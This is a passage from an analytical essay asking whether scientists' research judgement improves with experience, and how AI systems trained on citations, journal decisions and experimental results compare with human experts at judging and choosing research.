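*Q* changed little over a career. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it from the first and second halves of the work of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1 per cent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than they would if the papers were randomly ordered. This is weak evidence about any one physicist, because two estimates based on 25 papers each can easily differ by 70 per cent by chance. But chance differences should mostly cancel out over hundreds of physicists, and the researchers saw no systematic change.

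The model's *Q* could include research taste, along with technical skill and advantages such as a good university. Everyone draws *p* from the same distribution, so a scientist who reliably chose problems with twice the potential would get a *Q* twice as high. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know where *Q* comes from. Their sample leaves out people who quit early, so it can't show how much scientists learn in their first few years.

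### Do senior academics forecast better?

Forecasting studies compare people more fairly, because everyone predicts the same results and the researchers can score each answer. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) used an experiment in which thousands of online workers pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each treatment gave workers a different incentive, such as a small payment, a delayed payment or a donation to charity. The researchers told 208 academics the average scores for three treatments and asked them to forecast the averages for the other 15.

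In DellaVigna and Pope's study, a typical academic's forecasts were off by 169 points, or about 9 per cent of the average score. Assistant professors were, if anything, more accurate than associate and full professors. Of three groups of academics divided by citations, the least-cited did best. Adjusting for the time and care the academics took made no difference, so senior people hadn't simply rushed.

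More specific experience didn't help either. Behavioural economists, psychologists and economic theorists were about equally accurate. Academics who had published on the topic of a treatment forecast it no more accurately than they forecast the other treatments, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about 5 per cent of the average error. The half of the academics who had used the same pool of online workers in their own research did no better than the other half.

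General training made more difference, but only to the size of people's errors. Economics PhD students did about as well as the academics, while business students and online workers made larger errors. These two groups mostly guessed too low for every treatment, perhaps because of how the survey's sliders were set. When DellaVigna and Pope scored only whether people put the treatments in the right order, both groups did about as well as the academics. Someone deciding which experiment to run mainly needs to get the order right.

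One key-pressing experiment could easily be unusual. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts before they announce their results. The platform had gathered over 53,000 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and results were available for 66 of the projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the relevant field again made no difference to accuracy.

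A panel of motivated people who forecast repeatedly was more accurate, but repeat forecasters in general were not. If practice alone improved forecasts, repeat forecasters in general should have improved too, so the panel's advantage probably came from motivation or from who joined it. Some people forecast consistently better than others across studies. As with *Q*, people seem to differ in lasting ways that have little to do with how long they have worked.

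The best evidence that experience helps comes from Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building*. They asked 13 senior social scientists and 60 doctoral students to predict which features of an academic paper, such as its field or the share of its authors who were women, were associated with discussing racial or gender inequality. Perfect predictions scored 1, and guessing scored about 0.

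Senior scientists and students did about equally well on single features. The harder tasks were to pick the most important of 78 possible pairs of features and give the direction of each pair's effect. For gender inequality, people who had published on inequality scored 0.118 on the pairs and the others scored −0.042, a statistically significant difference. For racial inequality, senior scientists scored 0.205 and students 0.111, but there were so few senior scientists that this difference could easily be due to chance.

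Experience may help mainly with hard predictions, but Li and colleagues made eight comparisons, by seniority and by expertise on each of four tasks. If the comparisons were independent and experience had no effect, at least one would still reach significance by chance about a third of the time. The researchers warn against drawing a general conclusion and describe earlier evidence on seniority and expertise as mixed.

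Experience may even teach people the wrong thing. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalysed five studies in which 640 professionals had predicted experimental results. The professionals did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect, and often did worse. They overestimated how well interventions work and how often published findings replicate. We would expect these errors from people who had learned from a record that omits most failures, and reading more of that record wouldn't correct the errors. However, behavioural scientists may also be optimistic about their field for other reasons.

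### Do referees improve?

The largest study of referees over time comes from the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors rate each review from one to five. Michael Callaham, its editor-in-chief, and the biostatistician Charles McCulloch analysed 14,808 reviews that 1,499 referees wrote over 14 years. *The Performance of Scientific Peer Reviewers* (2010) reports that 92 per cent of the referees got slowly but steadily worse. Times Higher Education's *Time and experience are no friends of peer review* reports that the decline remained after the researchers allowed for some editors rating more harshly than others.

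The decline was small. Marginal Revolution's *Referees get worse as they age* (2009) quotes a news report that put the average fall in the early results at 0.04 points a year. At that rate, a referee who began at the journal's average of 3.6 would score 3.2 after ten years. The journal's average stayed the same because new referees with higher scores kept joining.

The figure of 92 per cent probably makes the decline look more uniform than it was. The referees averaged only about ten reviews each, too few to show a clear trend for one person, so the analysis must have relied heavily on the trend for the whole group. Selection may also have contributed to the decline. If editors keep inviting referees whose first reviews impressed them, those referees' scores will tend to fall, because some of the early high scores were due to luck.

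The ratings also don't measure whether referees judged the manuscripts correctly. Referees score well for constructive comments on a study's design, writing and interpretation, and for giving the editor useful context. An experienced referee who rejects a paper in two lines for a fatal flaw could be right and still get a low score. Retraction Watch's *Do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) reports that Callaham and McCulloch suggest ageing may explain some of the decline, since doctors' performance is also known to fall with age.

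Advice from experienced referees doesn't seem to help beginners much either. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality* reports a trial that paired some new referees with senior ones. The first three reviews averaged 3.5 points for the 24 referees with mentors and 3.4 for the 22 without. The trial was probably too small to detect a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that a good mentor can quickly replace years of experience.

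### Why doesn't experience help more?

Poor feedback is the obvious explanation. Referees seldom discover whether their advice was right, and scientists choosing research problems mostly don't get the rapid, unequivocal feedback that Kahneman and Klein's test requires. Scientists do respond when the feedback is clear. After Li and colleagues showed people the real results, those whose predictions had been furthest off changed their theories the most, but nobody tested whether their next predictions were better.

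Judgement may also level off early. Suppose a scientist predicts a new result by averaging the results of *n* similar experiments, each with a standard deviation of σ. Her typical error is

σ√(1 + 1/*n*),

where the 1 stands for the randomness of the new experiment and 1/*n* for the error in her average. After 10 experiments, her typical error is 1.049σ, and after 50 it is 1.010σ. Five times the experience has reduced her error by less than 4 per cent, which is too little for most of these studies to detect.

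This holds only if she has a few broad things to learn. If the same experiments cover ten unrelated topics, she goes from one experiment per topic to five, and her error falls by about 23 per cent. DellaVigna and Pope would probably have noticed a difference that large between junior and senior academics.

If judgement does level off early, the number of human outcomes that matters for the data-volume argument is smaller than the career total. Our middle estimate for a career is 49 effective outcomes. If a scientist stops improving after 15, her taste doesn't come from the other 34, and an AI would need to match only what she learned from the first 15.

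Senior scientists may also take on harder problems, so that better judgement doesn't lead to more success. This could help explain the flat citation record but not the forecasts, because everyone predicted the same experiments. Professors may also lose touch with experiments once they stop running them. The academics who had used the same pool of online workers forecast no better, which counts slightly against this, although some of them may not have run such a study for years.

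Citations are a poor measure of judgement, and could either overstate or understate how much it improves. Scientists usually become better known as they get older, which should bring them more citations even if their judgement stays the same, so a flat citation record could hide a decline. But a scientist who learns to drop bad projects sooner may publish more papers without getting more citations for each. Identifying a good problem was the first of Shockley's hurdles, so better judgement should raise the number of papers. The most successful physicists almost tripled their yearly output during their careers, although much of that increase probably came from leading larger groups.

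More than one of these explanations could be true. Poor feedback and early levelling off seem the most likely, because only they can easily explain both the forecasts and the citations. The table lists data that would help distinguish the five.

| Explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Feedback is too slow or misleading | Later forecasts by two groups chosen at random, only one of which sees each result promptly |
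| Judgement levels off early | Yearly tests of the same people, starting before their doctorates |
| Senior scientists take on harder problems | Judgements of the same proposals by junior and senior scientists |
| Senior scientists lose touch with experiments | Forecasts by senior scientists who still run experiments and by those who have stopped |
| Citations measure judgement badly | Experts' ratings of each choice of project, including abandoned ones, without knowing who made it |

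Such a study could be done with a hundred junior and a hundred senior scientists making 15 forecasts each, if the forecasts were independent. By the sample-size formula used earlier, distinguishing a group that is right 60 per cent of the time from one that is right 65 per cent of the time takes about 1,470 forecasts from each. In practice, many people would get the same surprising experiment wrong, so the researchers would need more experiments as well as more people.

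## Should an AI be compared with one scientist or with a whole field?

Scientists' judgement seems to improve little with experience, but fields do get better at research. A first-year doctoral student in medicine knows that a trial should assign patients to treatments at random. Hardly any eminent doctor knew this in 1900. She learned it from her field rather than from failed trials of her own. So it isn't obvious whether we should compare an AI with one scientist's career, which contains about 49 effective outcomes on our middle estimate, or with everything the scientist's field has learned.

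### The case for the career baseline

One person or a small team usually decides which experiment to run next, and they can use only what they know or can find out in time. If a chemist in Osaka discovers that a reaction fails and a chemist in Leeds never hears about it, the chemist in Leeds can't use that result to choose an experiment. The field baseline therefore compares the AI with a decision-maker who doesn't exist, because nobody has the whole field's experience.

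The gap between one person and the field may also be growing. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that people absorb knowledge at a limited rate, so as knowledge accumulates they must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly. He tested this on American patents, including 2.1 million granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors working alone became about 6 per cent less likely each decade to switch to another technology between patents, and inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years a decade.

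Jones illustrates the point with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world who did.

Inventors are not typical scientists, and teams can grow for other reasons, such as cheaper travel. New theories can also replace old ones, so a growing literature doesn't always mean more to learn. In a comment on *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay that disputes Jones's argument, a reader objects that people still study Newton's mechanics after Einstein. Anyone developing a new theory also has to know the old one to explain why the new one is better.

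If Jones is right, a team is a fairer comparison than one person, but a small team doesn't raise the baseline much. If four scientists each have 49 effective outcomes, the team has at most 196, and fewer if its members worked on the same projects or read the same papers.

### What a scientist inherits

The case for comparing an AI with a whole field is that a scientist's own outcomes are only a small part of what she uses. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, describe societies as collective brains, in which people copy one another selectively and build up techniques that nobody could recreate in a lifetime. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Swan made theirs a commercial success. Darwin and Wallace reached the idea of natural selection separately, but both had read the same essays by Malthus and travelled among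 islands.

People can also use an inherited technique without understanding why it works. In her first week, a machine-learning student learns from one sentence in a textbook or from a supervisor to keep her test questions out of the training data. Researchers may have needed dozens of misleading results to learn this. We count none of those results toward her total, because she saw none of the projects that produced them.

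Some evidence suggests that the knowledge scientists inherit from their field matters more than later experience. The economics PhD students in DellaVigna and Pope's study forecast about as well as the professors, presumably because they had picked up most of what they needed from courses, advisers and a few years of reading.

Scientists and AIs trained on papers both inherit the field's experience. If we count every paper an AI has processed but only the outcomes a scientist has seen first-hand, we leave out what she inherited and greatly overstate the AI's experience relative to hers. We could avoid this by counting inherited lessons for both, but nobody knows how many outcomes a textbook should count as.

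An AI and a student also learn different things from earlier scientists. An AI can read far more textbooks and papers than any student, but a supervisor can show the student how to grease a screw thread or when to distrust an instrument. Both may follow outdated rules, because textbooks seldom describe the failures behind a rule in enough detail for a reader to judge whether it still applies.

### A field of 50,000 papers

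A made-up field shows how much depends on the baseline. Suppose it has 5,000 scientists, who each put their names on 40 papers over 30 years, with four authors on each paper. The field then produces

5,000 × 40 / 4 = 50,000 papers.

Multiplying scientists by papers without dividing by four would count every paper four times. If one scientist reads 20 articles a month for 30 years, that makes 7,200 readings, which cover at most 14 per cent of the field's papers. Our middle estimate is 2,400 new articles, which is less than 5 per cent of the field's papers even if she reads nothing from other fields.

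Between one scientist and the whole field, we can use a research organisation as the baseline. A laboratory or company pools the experience of many people and can outlast all of them. Suppose each member reads 2,400 of the 50,000 papers, chosen at random. The share of papers that at least one of *n* members has read is

1 − (1 − 0.048)^*n*.

That is 18 per cent for a team of four, 91 per cent for an organisation of 50 and almost everything for one of 200. The table compares these groups with an AI that has read every paper.

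| Baseline | Papers that somebody has read | The AI has read |
|---|---|---|
| One scientist | 2,400 | 21 times as many |
| Team of four | 8,900 | 5.6 times as many |
| Organisation of 200 | nearly 50,000 | about the same number |
| Whole field | 50,000 | the same number |

Real colleagues read some of the same papers, so an organisation of 200 would miss some, but in a large organisation almost any paper that matters has probably been read by someone. The harder problem is getting that person's knowledge to whoever is making the decision. The decision-maker may not know that a colleague read about the same method six years ago, and the colleague may have forgotten it.

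Scientists in the field also learn from projects that never appear in its papers. If three-quarters of the papers represent distinct projects and scientists abandon one project for each one they publish, the field has carried out about 75,000 projects. An AI that has read every paper has seen at most half of them. By this measure, it has much more experience than any one scientist but much less than the field as a whole.

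Even against one scientist, the AI's advantage is smaller than 21 to 1, because many papers repeat each other. Suppose the AI learns as much from each paper as our scientist does, with a learning weight of 0.02. If the 50,000 papers cover 2,500 approaches, with 20 papers on each, they are worth about 149 effective outcomes after the discount for repetition. If they cover only 500 approaches, with 100 papers on each, they are worth about 33. So reading the whole field could give the AI three times as many effective outcomes as one scientist's career, or somewhat fewer than one career. An AI that learns more slowly would get less from each paper, but it would probably lose less to repetition, because it would still learn something from the hundredth paper on the same approach.

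The right baseline depends on the claim. The data-volume argument concludes that an AI can match a scientist's taste, so it calls for the career baseline, with an allowance for what the scientist inherited. A company deciding whether an AI should choose its experiments should compare the AI with its own staff, who can consult each other. The field baseline suits larger claims, such as the claim that AI will notice patterns every scientist in a field has missed. Having read a large number of papers is much weaker evidence for that kind of claim, because the field's scientists, between them, have read those papers too.

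### Sharing experience without losing it

Colleagues have to describe their experience to each other in words, which loses much of the detail. Copies of one AI could exchange complete records of their experiments, or their developers could train a single model on all the records.

Muthukrishna and Henrich use a simple model to explain why losses in transmission matter. Suppose *n* people try to learn a skill from the best practitioner, whose level is *z*. On average they fall short by *α*, which is small when people copy accurately, while *β* sets how much their results vary. The model uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results, which implies that the best learner reaches an average level of

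*z* − *α* + *β* ln *n*.

The next generation then learns from that person, so the skill improves over time only if *β* ln *n* is greater than *α*. If *α* is five times *β*, it takes about 150 learners to keep the skill from declining. If better teaching reduces *α* to three times *β*, about 20 are enough. A small group that teaches well can therefore sustain as much skill as a much larger one that doesn't.

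An exact copy of an AI loses nothing and adds no variation, so *α* and *β* are both zero. Without variation, no copy will do better than the original by luck, so copies can improve only by learning something new. Muthukrishna and Henrich warn that too much contact between people can also reduce the variety of their ideas, although they think human societies are still far from that point.

To see how much sharing could add, suppose that AI copies replace all 5,000 scientists in our field and carry out the same 75,000 projects. The total number of outcomes would stay the same. But if each copy could learn as much from another copy's records as from a project of its own, it could draw on about 1,600 effective outcomes, even if the projects covered only 500 approaches. That is more than 30 times our middle estimate for a human career. If the AI learned only a fiftieth as much from each project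 as a scientist does, the figure would fall to about 33, which is below our middle estimate for one career. So even with perfect sharing, an AI would need to learn reasonably well from each outcome.

### Why a field gains from disagreement

Fields also learn from choices that most of their members think are mistakes. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked.

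Kitcher shows that the community can do better if some chemists choose the less promising method. Let *p*₁ be the highest chance of success that the first method can reach with unlimited effort and *p*₂ the same for the second. Suppose that *n* people working on method *i* have a chance of success of

*p*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*an*)),

where *a* sets how quickly extra people help. If at most one method can work and there are *N* chemists, the best number to assign to the first method is

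*n* = (*aN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*a*.

For example, let *N* be 100, *a* be 0.05, *p*₁ be 0.5 and *p*₂ be 0.3. The community should assign 55 chemists to the first method and 45 to the second, which gives a 74 per cent chance of success. If all 100 use the better method, the chance is 50 per cent, because the last few dozen chemists add almost nothing.

Kitcher argues that ambition can produce a similar division of labour without anyone planning it. If the chemists want a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it, some will move to the less crowded method. With the same numbers, they split 66 to 34, and the chance of success is 73 per cent. Real scientists may stay with an unpopular theory for other reasons. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when most geologists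 thought it was physically impossible.

In this model, the chemists know the chances of success and how many people are using each method. Kitcher accepts that this is an idealisation. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a later research project, criticises his model and instead represents research approaches as points on a landscape. Each point has its own payoff, which scientists discover only by exploring. This seems closer to real research, where people often don't know which methods exist until somebody tries them.

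Thousands of copies of one AI might behave like the chemists who all chose X-rays. With the same evidence and taste, they would tend to prefer the same method. A company could tell some copies to try the other method more easily than it could persuade scientists to, but it would need to know which unpromising ideas were worth trying. Scientists in a field disagree partly because each has seen different outcomes, and their disagreement gives everyone some evidence about choices that most of them would have rejected.

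### AlphaGo Zero and new outcomes

Reading papers pools outcomes that somebody has already produced, but an AI can also produce new ones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a well-known example. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves and using no human games.

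The program's neural network takes a board position as input, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. A search program then uses the network to explore how the game might continue, running 1,600 simulations before each move, and usually finds a stronger move than the network would have chosen alone. After the games, training adjusts the network to choose moves more like those the search found and to predict the winner better, which improves the next round of searches.

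AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in about three days, and a larger version played 29 million in about 40 days. For comparison, we assume that a dedicated human player plays three games a day for 40 years, about 44,000 in all. Silver and colleagues say only that people built up their knowledge of Go from millions of games, so we assume that records of five million human games survive.

| Self-play run | Games | Compared with one player | Compared with recorded human games |
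|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | 110 times as many | about the same number |
| 40 days | 29 million | 660 times as many | about 6 times as many |

Here too, the result depends on whether the AI is compared with one person or with all players. The shorter run contains a hundred human careers' worth of practice, but possibly no more games than people have recorded. People must have played far more games than they recorded.

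The Go results also show that learning from new outcomes can work better than learning from old ones. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same structure to predict expert moves from human games. It played better at first and was always better at predicting what experts would do, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days and also found strategies of its own. An AI that learns to predict which projects scientists will consider good might likewise do worse than one that learns from projects it has tried.

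The program may not have been a quick learner, though. It took 36 hours to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol, or about 2.4 million games if it played at a steady rate. That is around 55 of our assumed careers. It was also slow to learn "ladders", a capturing sequence that human beginners pick up early. But people also learn Go from proverbs, books and teachers, so comparing games alone makes them look like faster learners than they are.

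This success is hard to repeat in research. AlphaGo Zero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could simulate any sequence of moves, and every game ended with an exact score. DeepMind could test each new version in 400 games against the best one so far and use it only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. A scientist can't run 400 projects to check whether her taste has improved. Nobody knows all the rules of biology, and scientists may still disagree about a project's value ten years after it ends.

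New research outcomes also arrive slowly. Our field of 5,000 scientists carries out about 2,500 projects a year, so it would need almost 2,000 years to produce as many outcomes as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. More researchers or AI copies would speed this up, but each project would still need equipment, materials or computing time.

Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar methods would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Parts of machine learning also fit this description, because a small model can train in an hour and a computer can score it. An AI could run thousands of such experiments and learn a lot about designing them, but much less about which problems are worth solving.

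## What have AI systems learned from the field's record so far?

AlphaGo Zero could play millions of new games, but an AI that learns research taste today mostly has to use outcomes that scientists have already published. This record contains evidence of approval, such as how often a paper was cited or which journal accepted it, and evidence of results, such as which of two methods did better on a test. Researchers have trained AI systems on both kinds of evidence, and these systems can often predict approval or results better than experts can. There is much less evidence that any AI system is good at choosing its own research.

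### Training on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used by far the largest set of outcomes, 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and year, but one had significantly more citations. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them in writing and picked one. Training rewarded it for picking the more cited paper.

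On 1,000 new pairs, the best trained model was right 82.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.7 per cent before training. An answer counted as right only if the model picked the correct paper in both orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would score about 25 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training, scored 81.6 per cent, a difference of 11 pairs that could easily be due to chance.

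The model also improved on kinds of papers it had not trained on. It scored 83.1 per cent on papers from 2025, which were published after its training data ended. A version trained only on computer science improved from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent on physics. When Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same author, or papers on similar topics, training still added 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model wasn't just learning to recognise famous people and popular subjects.

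However, abstracts usually state what the researchers found, which nobody knows when choosing a project. The model may have learned to recognise an impressive finding more than a promising idea. The main experiments also include no human judges, so we can't tell whether 82.7 per cent is better than a scientist would do.

Models seem to do much worse when they don't see a paper's results. In a small test with 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 read only a description of each paper's core idea. All three were poor at predicting which papers would gather citations fastest. The test was hard because the papers covered one narrow topic and all had at least 20 citations. None of the models had been trained on citation pairs, either.

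### Training on journal decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced each published article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing, without the results. A model then had to classify each pitch by the journal tier in which the article was published, using four tiers that experts had assigned beforehand, from exceptional to limited.

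In management research, Gong and colleagues trained models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on pitches for 120 articles published after June 2025. They gave the same test pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and to 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. The table shows how often the models and each group placed a pitch in the right tier.

| Judge | Right tier |
|---|---|
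| Guessing at random | 25% |
| Eleven leading models without this training, average | 31.1% |
| One junior researcher, average | 31.7% |
| One editor or board member, average | 36.2% |
| Best leading model without this training | 38.8% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best trained model | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, which probably makes the panels look slightly better than they were. The expert panels were small, with about three ratings per pitch. In panels of equal size, junior researchers did as well as senior ones, and neither career stage nor familiarity with the topic predicted who was accurate. The forecasting studies also found little benefit from experience.

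The trained model may have beaten the editors mainly because every example trained it on the one thing the test measured, while an editor has to learn many other things from what she reads. The amount of training data alone doesn't easily explain its lead. Its 4,479 examples are less than twice the 2,400 new articles our middle scientist reads in 30 years, and an editor will have seen many submissions as well. The model was also trained on a huge amount of general text beforehand, but so were the leading models, which did little better than chance.

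The gap also shrinks when the task is to compare two pitches. A trained version of GPT-4.1 picked the one from the higher tier 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.0 per cent before training and 78.7 per cent for GPT-5.2. The untrained models could often put pitches in order, but they misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Six of the eleven never put any article in the lowest tier. Similarly, the editors agreed moderately well on which pitches were better but drew the boundaries in different places.

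Some of the trained models may have learned from wording as well as ideas. When Gong and colleagues cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0 to 49.2 per cent, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent.

Training worked in all eight social sciences tested, with the best models scoring from 55.0 per cent in public administration to 85.5 per cent in psychology. The models also tended to be more confident when they were right, and they averaged 94.6 per cent across the eight fields on the tenth of predictions they were most confident about. An editor could therefore use such a model to sort the clear cases and spend her time on the rest. But no humans judged the pitches outside management, so psychologists might also find the psychology pitches easy to sort.

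Models did best when they learned directly from examples. A model trained to reason in writing before answering scored only 40.3 per cent in management, and giving the leading models the experts' criteria helped little. Gong and colleagues think editors rely on standards they can't fully put into words, as Collins's laser builders relied on details that nobody had written down.

### Is approval a good guide to merit?

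Gong and colleagues object to citations as a training signal because they take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections. They prefer journal decisions because these record what editors chose at the time. But a prestigious journal can publish a weak paper, and the models trained only on articles that some journal had accepted.

The formula below shows how much an imperfect signal matters. Suppose that the more-cited paper in a pair is the better project with probability *q*, and that a model predicts citations correctly with probability *a*. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model picks the better project with probability

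*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

With *a* at 0.83 and *q* at 0.7, this is

0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.63.

The value of *q* is invented, because nobody has an independent list of which projects were better. But a model that predicts citations correctly 83 per cent of the time could be right about merit only 63 per cent.

Random errors in citations tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, so a model can end up judging merit better than the citations it learned from. But the errors may be related. If scientists consistently over-cite fashionable topics, more examples will only teach the model to prefer those topics. Gong and colleagues accept that their models may inherit a preference for incremental work over novel work. An AI that used such a model to choose projects would make the literature more conventional, and the next model would learn from that literature.

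### Predicting results

Results avoid some of these problems, because a method can outperform others in a test even if nobody likes it. Gong and colleagues report that BrainGPT, an earlier system trained further on the neuroscience literature, predicted the results of new experiments better than neuroscientists did.

The system that Wen and colleagues trained beat panels of experts at picking the better of two published AI methods, but it may have done so partly by finding hints in related work, so they also tested it on new, unpublished ideas, including some that an AI had generated. It picked the better idea 63.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as its score in the comparison with experts. That accuracy is useful if each test is expensive, but it means the system is wrong more than a third of the time.

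In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained smaller models on results from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores. The trained models matched or beat much larger models without this training. The leaderboard records may contain errors, and all concern language processing.

The table lists the three trained systems for which we have scores. The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time on the journal task and half the time on the comparison of methods.

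| | Tong and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes used for training | 720,341 pairs of papers | 4,479 management articles | 6,000 pairs of methods |
| What the system predicts | Which paper has more citations | Which of four journal tiers | Which method scores higher |
| System's score | 82.7% | 59.2% | 64.4% |
| Human score | No comparison | 36.2% (one expert), 41.6% (majority) | 48.9% (panels of five) |
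| Main weakness | Abstracts give away results | A journal's tier is not the same as merit | Only 45 pairs in the human comparison |

Approval and results also inform different decisions. Knowing which method scores higher helps a researcher who has already picked a problem, but a method can score highest on a question nobody needed to answer. Citations and journal decisions are better evidence of whether other people found the question worthwhile. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Gong and colleagues show that a model trained on approval gets better at predicting results, so we don't know whether learning one helps with the other.

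### Does accuracy rise with more outcomes?

The data-volume argument predicts that an AI's judgement will keep improving as it sees more outcomes. Tong and colleagues provide the only curve that tests this directly. As their models trained on more pairs, accuracy rose in a roughly log-linear way, meaning that each doubling of the data added about the same number of percentage points:

accuracy = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*,

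where *n* is the number of pairs and *b* is the gain from each doubling.

If the best model's 13-point gain all came after its first 1,000 pairs, each of the roughly 9.5 doublings from 1,000 to 720,341 pairs added about 1.4 points. At that rate, another five points would take about 3.7 more doublings, or roughly nine million pairs. A paper can appear in more than one pair, but a collection of 2.1 million papers can't supply that many without a lot of repetition. The curve may also flatten before then, since luck affects how many citations a paper gets.

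More outcomes help, but each additional one helps less. The models also differed greatly in how much they learned from the same pairs. In one family, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion adjustable settings, reached 61.9 per cent, and the largest, with 32 billion, reached 81.5 per cent. An older 8-billion model from a different family reached only 57.9 per cent. A system that learns badly can therefore be trained on 720,000 outcomes and still judge worse than a better model did before any of this training.

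Recent outcomes may also be more useful than old ones. Gong and colleagues trained one management model on 3,368 articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the articles from 2025. It scored 46.7 per cent, while the same kind of model trained on recent articles scored 58.3 per cent. The model trained on older articles put too many pitches in the top tier, probably because journals had become more selective. Its training set was also a quarter smaller, which could explain part of the difference. What it learned seems to have gone out of date, as a scientist's lessons can, but it still did better than the editors' majority vote.

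### From judging research to proposing it

Picking the better of two ideas is easier than coming up with a good one. Tong and colleagues used their citation judge to train a second model, which read a paper and proposed a follow-up project. The judge compared several proposals, and training rewarded those that won most often. In about 80 per cent of comparisons, other AI models chose the trained model's proposals over those it wrote before training. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the only evidence that they improved is the other models' choices.

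*IdeaTaste* used papers by human researchers as the standard instead. AI agents could search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, and they wrote more than 90,000 research proposals. *IdeaTaste* then measured how closely these resembled the papers that people published in 2026 and, for comparison, how closely those papers resembled each other. The agents reached 26 per cent of this human level for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals barely narrowed the gap.

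This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from January, while the agents could use nothing later than 2025. Matching more human ideas also didn't guarantee better proposals. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched more human ideas than the other five models tested, but human reviewers rated its proposals lowest. Most of the six were small or cheap models, so the strongest systems of 2026 might do better.

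The reviews are better evidence of quality. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told which came from AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, they gave the human-written 2026 papers 71 for expected success and the AI proposals 50. The gap was much smaller for presentation, where the papers scored 62.5 and the proposals 58. However, reviewers identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-written, and some may have marked them down for that. The papers also described finished projects, so most of the human ideas that failed were already excluded. A fairer test would compare AI proposals with proposals that humans wrote before starting the work.

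In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments, five at a time. They set a threshold for success for each experiment and gave the probability that the result would pass it, and they ranked each set of five by how much the experiments were worth pursuing. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last.

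Three AI auditors and two AI novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents were fairly good at predicting results. Kanke scored their predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't). The agents scored 0.192, where lower is better. A forecast that gave every experiment the average success rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240.

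The agents were less good at choosing experiments. An agent's first choice matched the experiment that the auditors valued most 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. Always choosing the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points and a margin of error from −8 to 15. The agents may have used their judgement when they decided what to write first, but ranking the list afterwards added nothing measurable. The study included no human researchers, and the auditors were AI models that had already seen the results, so we don't know whether a scientist would have ranked the experiments better.

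### Choosing experiments when results come quickly

AI systems look more impressive when someone else chooses the problem and they can learn from each result as they go. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) compared 20 AI models with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, with at least two experts for each problem. The models and experts designed one experiment after another. A model that reaches the best expert's score with half as much computing counts as having twice the expert's taste.

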